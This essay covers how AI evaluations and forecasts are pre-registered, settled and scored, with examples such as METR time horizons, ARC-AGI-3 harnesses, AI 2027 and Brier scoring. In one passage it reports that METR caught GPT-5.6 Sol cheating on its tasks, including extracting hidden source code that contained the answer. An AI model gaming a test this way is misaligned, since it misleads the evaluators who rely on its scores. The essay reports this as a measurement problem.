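Researchers who evaluate AI systems often object that a fixed plan would be out of date before they finished. Carro, Burnell and colleagues designed the protocol in *PREP-Eval* with this problem in mind. It divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and review. Evaluators register the plan at the end of the third phase. At the end of the sixth, they add a final report that explains every deviation from the plan. A team in a hurry can go through the first three phases quickly, register the plan, collect comments and revise it, keeping each dated version.

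Filing new versions of a plan solves the problem of speed only if readers know which version counts. It has to be the last one filed before the evaluators saw any results, because a plan that can be changed to fit the results doesn't rule out any outcome. The protocol also allows private registration, which may be necessary for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can't compare a private plan with the report, but if the evaluators publish a hash of the plan when they register it, outsiders can check that the plan is unchanged once it is released and then make the comparison.

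Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six cases, five fitted to studies that other people had already completed and one hypothetical. The cases show that evaluators could fill in the protocol for very different kinds of work, but give no evidence that it would have changed a result. They also report that the UK AI Security Institute uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality, which offers some practical support.

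Registering decision rules along with the plan is another way to cope with change, according to Vaccaro. In one example, if an AI agent scores below 20% in a pilot test, the researchers will give it more context, and if it scores above 90%, they will switch to harder questions from a list prepared in advance. Forecasts of AI progress need such rules because the measures change so often. METR replaced or extended its set of tasks twice in 2026, and a one-year forecast registered in 2025 would have needed a rule for handling those changes.

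### When another run costs a dollar

Vaccaro mainly discusses studies in which language models take the place of human participants, for example in economic games. The researcher has to choose a model, a prompt, a level of randomness and a rule for handling refusals, and trying another combination takes seconds and costs pennies. To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards an irrelevant number presented earlier. Across 2,430 combinations of settings, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed anchoring and presented their agreement as evidence that the result was robust.

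Some of that spread may be real. The combinations included different model families and different distances between the anchor and the answer, and there is no reason to expect the same effect in all of them. The simulation shows how much selection could change the result, but not how often researchers select in this way.

John Horton and colleagues see little benefit in registering an experiment that anyone can rerun for a dollar in half a minute. Vaccaro replies that cheap reruns make it easier for researchers to secretly try many versions, and that rerunning the published version can't reveal the ones they discarded. This is a convincing argument that hidden searches are a problem, but a less convincing one that registration prevents them. A researcher can run all 2,430 combinations in an afternoon, register the best one, and then present a rerun of it as the test. Vaccaro's template asks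 researchers to disclose their pilot tests and to confirm that data collection has not begun, but a dishonest researcher can lie about both.

A date stamp is much stronger evidence when the forecast is about next year's models. Nobody outside the developers can run those models this year, so the date alone shows that an outside forecaster did not fit the claim to the outcome.

The worry that fixed plans discourage exploration is easier to answer, because Vaccaro's template lets researchers explore freely if they label the results as exploratory and test the interesting ones again under a registered plan. One of Hofman's students worried that the forms would have prevented an earlier project on the inner workings of language models, then realised that the project had been exploratory and would not have needed them. Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models improve faster than others could also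 be treated as exploratory, since researchers can now test it on scores from models released after the study.

### A rule that picked the window

Much can still go wrong when an analyst registers a plan and discloses changes to it, as a study of AI prices shows. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) set out to measure how fast the price of using AI models falls after adjusting for improvements in the models. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. Reasoning models use many more tokens per task, so the price per token can fall while the cost of a finished task does not. Zhu registered the analysis after finalizing the data set but before estimating anything, and kept a public log of deviations from the plan.

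The method estimates price changes within a window of several months, keeps the change for the latest month, then moves the window forward by a month and repeats. A 13-month window therefore uses up a year of data before it produces its first monthly change. Zhu had prices per token from early 2024, but prices per task only from March 2025 to August 2026, which left five monthly changes in the price per task.

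Zhu compared the two prices using a rule stated in advance, which was to choose the longest window that left both series with at least 12 monthly index values in common. Over the resulting seven-month window, the price per task fell more slowly than the price per token, and the September version of the paper reported that the price per task had stopped falling. Over the 13-month window that Zhu used for the main price index, however, the price per task fell faster than the price per token.

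The rule had a sensible purpose, since five monthly changes are very few. If it came before the results, as Zhu reports, nobody chose seven months to get a particular sign. But the minimum of 12 values was also a choice. A minimum of 11 would have allowed an eight-month window, and a minimum of six would have allowed 13 months. Even with a minimum of 12, the rule would select 13 months by February 2027 because more data would be available. A conclusion that depends on such a detail is fragile, even if the analyst chose the detail in advance.

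Zhu calculated the uncertainty interval for the seven-month difference by three methods. Two of the intervals included zero. The third, from 0.017 to 1.952, barely excluded zero, and Zhu acknowledged that this interval was slightly too narrow. In a November revision, Zhu withdrew the result and described 13 months as the pre-specified window. The revised estimates still have opposite signs, +0.79 for seven months and −0.48 for 13, and all of the intervals include zero.

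The plan could have guarded against this. Vaccaro recommends registering a set of reasonable analyses and a rule for combining them. Zhu could have registered windows of seven, 10 and 13 months and promised to claim a difference only if it had the same sign in all three. Under that rule, the September paper would have reported no clear result.

Zhu also moved the end of the main period after looking at the data. The main price index originally ran to August 2026 and showed log prices falling by 0.73 a year, or about 52%. In the revision it stops in July, and the fall is 0.51, or about 40%. Only August's prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. With that switch, 286 of July's 295 listings disappeared, and 233 of August's 242 were new. Among the models priced in both months, the typical price did not change.

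An earlier rule had kept August in the data, and Zhu admits to excluding the month only after inspecting its figures. Registration should make people suspicious of such decisions. Here the suspicion is easy to answer, because the reason concerns the source of the data, Zhu reports the result with and without August, and excluding the month made the headline finding smaller.

A third problem came from following the plan. Zhu's measure of each model's capability contains error, and the registered method of correcting for it turned out to understate how strongly price depends on capability. That method gives the fall of 0.51 a year. A different correction gives 0.75, and ignoring the error gives 0.89. Zhu does not know which of the three is right for these data, so the revised paper reports all of them and identifies the one specified in the plan. Otherwise, readers could not tell whether Zhu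 had chosen the smallest figure out of caution or had kept to the plan.

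## Writing a forecast that can be settled, and grading it

A dated record of a forecast can't fill gaps in its resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the forecast came true. These criteria often have gaps, even after experienced editors have checked them. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that the forecasting platform Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions.

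The criteria for a forecast about AI progress should specify the source and its version, the harness (the software that connects a model to a test), how to treat cheating, the time window, a fallback in case the measure disappears, and who will judge the outcome. In 2026, several results depended on a detail that a forecaster could easily have omitted.

### Details that decide the outcome

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's estimated 50% time horizon depends on how METR counts cheating attempts.

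| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A forecast of a horizon above 24 hours would be wrong under the standard rule and right under the other two. At the 89-day doubling time METR estimated in January, the horizon would take more than a year to grow from 11.3 to 270 hours.

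Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and discarding it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures robust. The criteria should therefore specify how to score cheating and whether a figure can settle the forecast when its publisher doubts it.

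The harness mattered just as much for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

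| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both scores are correct. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. The Standard harness score also depends heavily on how much reasoning the tester allows. OpenAI used the 99.9% on its launch page and called the test saturated. News reports then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains the mismatch and corrects the site's own coverage. The mismatched comparison made Astra's score look thirteen times as high as Sol's, but in the same harness it was eight times as high.

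A careful forecaster could have anticipated this, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of the same two features on Sol five weeks before Astra's release. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, so a forecast that names only "the ARC-AGI-3 score published by ARC Prize" is still ambiguous.

Versions and dates cause less obvious problems. At the end of January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 held METR's record, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the old task suite and 320 on the new one. A forecast that the record would pass five hours (300 minutes) by then failed on the old suite but came true on the new one. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, but METR didn't add it to its chart until 8 May. The result of a forecast with a 30 April deadline would depend on whether the deadline applied to the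 model's release or to the publication of its score.

The threshold should also be far enough from the current record that measurement error is unlikely to determine the result. METR says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### When the measure runs out

In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its January suite had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but according to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or more. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, few failures remain to set an upper limit on its horizon. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

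That suite could not have settled a forecast that the record would reach 40 hours by October. METR also doesn't promise to test every model, and in August its chart still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November, so a forecast tied to METR's latest suite can still be settled when one tied to a particular version no longer can. But the forecaster has to accept a test that did not exist when they wrote the forecast.

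A harder problem arises when the benchmark itself is flawed. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that developers had long used to compare models' coding ability. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so even a very capable model that had not seen the answers and failed all of these problems would score at most 84%. A forecast of 85% would therefore have depended partly on whether models had seen the answers in training.

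If a benchmark is retired and the forecaster has not named a fallback, the judge has to choose one after seeing the results. Annulling the forecast tends to discard correct forecasts of fast progress, because publishers often retire a benchmark when models score too high on it. One remedy is to count the threshold as reached if the publisher retires the benchmark because scores are near the maximum, and to annul the forecast only if it is retired for another reason.

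Sources can also fail without anyone retiring them. Bosse and colleagues had an expert settle a sample of 100 questions by hand, and three had to be annulled. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the named sources never published the required figures for the other two.

### Choosing a judge

Someone other than the forecaster should judge the forecast. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes that a regulator write new tests and describe them to the model's developer. The developer, who cannot run the tests, predicts whether the model will pass each one, and a judge compares the predictions with the results. Chan also suggests comparing the developer's accuracy with that of outsiders who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. If the outsiders do better, the developer probably doesn't understand its model well.

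*Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes how this benchmark for AI forecasters collects and grades forecasts in a cycle that repeats every two weeks. The organisers publish 500 questions at midnight and accept forecasts until the end of that day. They release all the forecasts a day later and start settling the questions after two weeks.

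Settling a well-written question doesn't take long. The expert that Bosse and colleagues hired took an average of 13 minutes per question, with help from AI. The judge should save a copy of the source on the day of the decision, because web pages change. One of the AI judges in that study looked only at the current version of a government page, while another found archived copies from the period in question.

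### A worked registration

The registration below is an illustrative forecast that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) will rise at twice its old pace for a year. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's score of 167, the best score should reach 182 at the old pace of 15 points a year, or 197 at twice that pace.

A forecast of "197 by September 2027" can't show on its own that the doubled pace was sustained, because a one-off jump of 15 points followed by a year of ordinary progress would also reach 197. To rule this out, the forecaster has to set a pass mark for each half-year. The old pace gives 7.5 points in half a year and the doubled pace gives 15, so a natural pass mark is halfway between, at 11.25.

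| Item | Registered text |
|---|---|
| Claim | The best ECI score will rise at twice its old pace of 15 points a year |
| Window | 3 September 2026 to 3 September 2027, divided at 3 March 2027 |
| Test | The best score rises by at least 11.25 points in each half |
| Source and version | The scores that Epoch AI publishes on 2 November 2027, with all three scores taken from that one file |
| Models | Any model publicly released by the date in question |
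| Harness and cheating | Scores count as Epoch AI publishes them, and the judge makes no corrections |
| Fallback | If Epoch AI has stopped publishing the index, the judge applies its published method to its public benchmark results; if that is impossible, the forecast is annulled |
| Judge | A named person with no stake in the result |
| Probability | 20% |

The two-month delay gives Epoch AI time to score models released near the deadline. All three scores come from one file because refitting the index can shift old scores, including Astra's 167. The table shows how the test would treat five possible paths.

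| Path | First half | Second half | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.5 | 7.5 | 182 | Fails both halves |
| 15-point jump early on | 22.5 | 7.5 | 197 | Fails the second half |
| Doubled pace for six months only | 15 | 7.5 | 189.5 | Fails the second half |
| Doubled pace throughout | 15 | 15 | 197 | Passes |
| Pace starts at 15 and doubles smoothly over the year | 9.0 | 12.7 | 188.6 | Fails the first half |

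On the last path, progress accelerates, but the forecast still fails because it claimed a doubling from the start. Someone who expects AI research to accelerate itself should register a different claim, for example that the second half of the period will bring a larger gain than the first.

Measurement error can still produce the wrong verdict. If each score has a 90% interval of about 3 points either way and the errors are independent, a half-year at the old pace has a 7% chance of passing. An early jump would then pass both halves about 7% of the time, but it would almost always pass a single full-year test with a pass mark of 189.5. The stricter two-half test would also fail a true doubling about 15% of the time.

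Another flaw in this registration is that its window opens on the day a record-setting model came out but closes on an arbitrary day. If a new record arrives every two months, the best score on an arbitrary day is about a month out of date. At the doubled pace, that lowers the measured gain in the first half by 2.5 points and reduces the chance that a true doubling passes to roughly 60%. Starting the window a month after Astra's release would remove most of this shortfall.

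The forecaster also has to choose which estimate of the old pace to use. OpenAI measures 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, while Epoch AI gives 14 since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The pass mark would be 12.3 with OpenAI's figure and 10.5 with Epoch AI's, so a gain of 11.5 points in each half would pass with Epoch AI's figure and fail with OpenAI's.

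Passing would not prove that the pace exactly doubled, because any pace above 1.5 times the old one would pass if measured without error. This matters for a current dispute over Anthropic's index. In an informal comment in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of the index and found, without a statistical test, that a jump at Mythos followed by 1.63 times the old pace fits the scores quite well. At that pace, the ECI would gain 12.2 points every half-year and pass.

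A forecast registered in December 2026 with the same starting point could not get full credit, because OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and half of the first period had passed. thezvi describes the release in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A new registration would need a new starting score and new dates.

### Christiano's definition and the olympiad bet

A forecast can also define its terms precisely when the question is much broader than a benchmark score. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a "slow takeoff", in which advanced AI transforms the economy gradually instead of all at once, as one where world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

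The four years must end before the single year begins. If output doubled in one year and did not shrink in the surrounding years, it would also double over any four-year interval that included that year, so without this requirement even the most sudden takeoff would count as slow.

Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, about six times the recent rate, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. Whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast depends on how quickly growth speeds up. If the growth rate doubles every two years, the takeoff is slow, because the four-year doubling finishes about 20 months before the one-year doubling begins. It is fast if the growth rate doubles every year, since the four-year doubling then finishes about five weeks after the one-year doubling begins.

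The definition doesn't specify whose measure of world output to use, and statistical agencies revise their figures for years, which could change the result when the margin is as small as five weeks. But it did turn a dispute about the shape of progress into a claim that could be proved wrong.

Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt progress than Christiano did, also looked for a question that would be settled sooner. In *IMO Challenge Bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded their probabilities that an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within its time limits. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem.

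He also set a rule for identifying the hardest problem. It would normally be the sixth, but the third would count instead in some cases, including when the third was in combinatorics and the sixth in algebra. This clause applied in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved the sixth problem but not the third. AlphaProof also took up to three days on some problems, so it would have exceeded the time limit too. Without these two rules, the sides would have seriously disputed whether the hardest problem had been solved.

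In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, while former medallists graded OpenAI's. The gold-medal result favoured Yudkowsky. Neither model solved the sixth problem, the hardest that year under Christiano's rule, so his 4% forecast did well.

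### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 8% doesn't become simply wrong when the event happens. To grade probabilities, forecasters use a scoring rule, and the most common is the one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950):

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 20% forecast in the worked registration would score 0.04 if the claim failed and 0.64 if it came true. A 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way.

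The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70%, their expected score is 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). If they exaggerate and report 90%, their expected score is 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better.

The logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in *Rational Decisions* (1952), has the same property but penalizes confident errors much more. It is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in bits. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that happens scores 6.6 bits, and one who gives it 0% scores infinity, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1.

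The olympiad result shows the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in a 2022 tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) gives the probabilities from the tournament's AI experts and from its superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
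|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 2.6 bits |
| AI experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 3.5 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 3.6 bits |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 5.4 bits |

Everyone thought gold was unlikely, so everyone scores worse than a coin toss. Yudkowsky beats Christiano by one bit because he gave the result twice the probability. If no AI had reached gold, Christiano would have beaten him by only 0.13 bits, because the probabilities they gave that outcome, 92% and 84%, were close. The bet could therefore provide noticeable evidence for Yudkowsky's view but hardly any for Christiano's.

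An average Brier score also mixes two skills. Calibration is whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Refinement is how well a forecaster separates the events that will happen from those that won't. Bosse and colleagues use a standard formula that connects them:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. In one set of 1,499 questions, 29% of the answers were yes, which gives an uncertainty of about 0.206. Someone who answered 29% every time would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.206, despite knowing nothing about any particular question. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a calibration error of 0.013 and a refinement of 0.085, for a score of 0.134.

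### How many forecasts a verdict needs

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose one forecaster's predictions come true 70% of the time in the long run and another's 60%. Over 20 questions, the better forecaster would get 14 right on average and the other 12, but chance typically moves each count by about two.

To distinguish the two rates reliably, a test needs enough questions to keep both kinds of error small. With a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, the number is

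n = [(1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.1]² ≈ 181

So it takes about 180 questions, and they have to be independent. Forecasts about AI rarely are. If progress is faster than expected, scores in mathematics, coding and science all tend to come in high together. When every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, n questions carry only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 180 questions are worth fewer than 10, and no number of further questions of the same kind would raise the total above 10. A forecaster who makes 200 predictions about AI for the same year has therefore largely made one prediction about the pace of progress.

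Spreading questions over many subjects helps, which is one reason Bosse and colleagues drew theirs from court cases, hurricanes, markets and diplomacy. Giving rival forecasters the same questions also helps, because hard questions then affect both. The separate 95% intervals for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 overlapped slightly, but when Bosse and colleagues resampled the shared questions 10,000 times, Gemini 3 Pro came first every time. Neither method helps to judge whether a particular person is good at predicting AI progress over several years, and the record will probably never be long enough to show that.

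### How recorded forecasts have fared

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario describing month by month how AI could reach superintelligence within about three years. It included enough numbers for readers to check its predictions. In early 2026, the group compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted. It later raised the estimate to about 75%.

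A simple way to calculate such a figure is to divide the actual gain by the predicted one. According to a commenter on the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 64% when the scenario came out. The scenario's forecast was 85% by the end of August 2025, and the actual score was about 75%. The score therefore rose about 11 points instead of the predicted 21, or roughly half the predicted pace. The later audit makes even this estimate uncertain, since faulty tests may have held the scores down.

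If the overall ratio stayed constant, it would also give new dates for the scenario's events. The scenario has AI overtaking the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen around March 2028, and at 75%, around November 2027. A delay of 8 to 12 months on a two-year forecast is a fairly good result for a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast. But the grading is a self-assessment, and the average depends on which predictions the graders include.

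The same scenario gets very different grades on other measures. thezvi considers METR's November estimate of a roughly twofold research speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Naam finds that the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success in real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario predicted. The grades differ because one is based on research speed, another on benchmark scores and the third on everyday work. The scenario gave specific numbers but didn't establish in advance which measure would decide whether it was on schedule.

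The Forecasting Research Institute's participants mostly erred in the opposite direction. Superforecasters and AI experts both expected slower progress than occurred on four AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, including the olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and AI experts had given them 24.6%. This is a poor result, but the four outcomes probably share a cause, so they count as fewer than four independent failures.

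The institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts. In 2026, it warned that recent benchmark results suggested the median panellist was again substantially underestimating progress. This is an early indication rather than a grade, because many of the panel's deadlines have not arrived. The median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives this century, so nobody can grade that forecast for a long time.

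Another recorded forecast was overtaken within months. A team measuring how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning used data up to April 2026 to predict that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by 2030. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The whole range is above 7 minutes, so Astra passed the first milestone more than a year early. It is unclear whether Astra has also reached 30 minutes, because it solves nearly all of the team's tasks.

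### Updating a forecast and redefining it

Forecasters should change their minds when new evidence arrives. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote in November 2026 that an intelligence explosion now seemed likely "in 2027 after all". METR's findings about Anthropic had come out that month, although Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence.

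Updating a forecast means recording a new date and probability while keeping the old forecast on the record under its original terms. If an intelligence explosion comes in 2027, Kokotajlo's November forecast will have been right, but the scenario's benchmark predictions for 2025 will still have been too fast. Redefining a forecast means changing what its words mean, for example by shifting "intelligence explosion" from AI that automates all AI research to AI that merely doubles the speed of that research. Such a shift could easily go unnoticed because, as thezvi notes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, people who discuss timelines are often talking about different milestones.

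A forecaster's score should still depend on when they update, because otherwise they could wait until the result was nearly certain and take full credit. The usual remedy is to average the score over time. Someone who gives an event 30% for six months and 60% for the next six scores 0.325 if it happens, the average of 0.49 and 0.16. Grading only their final forecast would give them 0.16. thezvi makes a similar point about the reaction to METR's report, arguing that many people were making an update they should have made months earlier.

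A forecast needs a numerical probability to be graded. Christiano told an audience in November that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. He gave a clear window but no clear probability. If no such disaster happens by May 2027, his score would be 0.0025 if he meant 5% and 0.09 if he meant 30%.

Christiano's 2018 definition can still be applied exactly as he wrote it. World output has recently grown by roughly 3% a year. Suppose it keeps that pace from 2024 to 2026, and a one-year doubling begins at the start of 2028. For a four-year doubling to finish before then, output would have to grow by 83% in 2027 alone. A doubling that sudden would almost certainly count as a fast takeoff, whatever Christiano or anyone else now expects.
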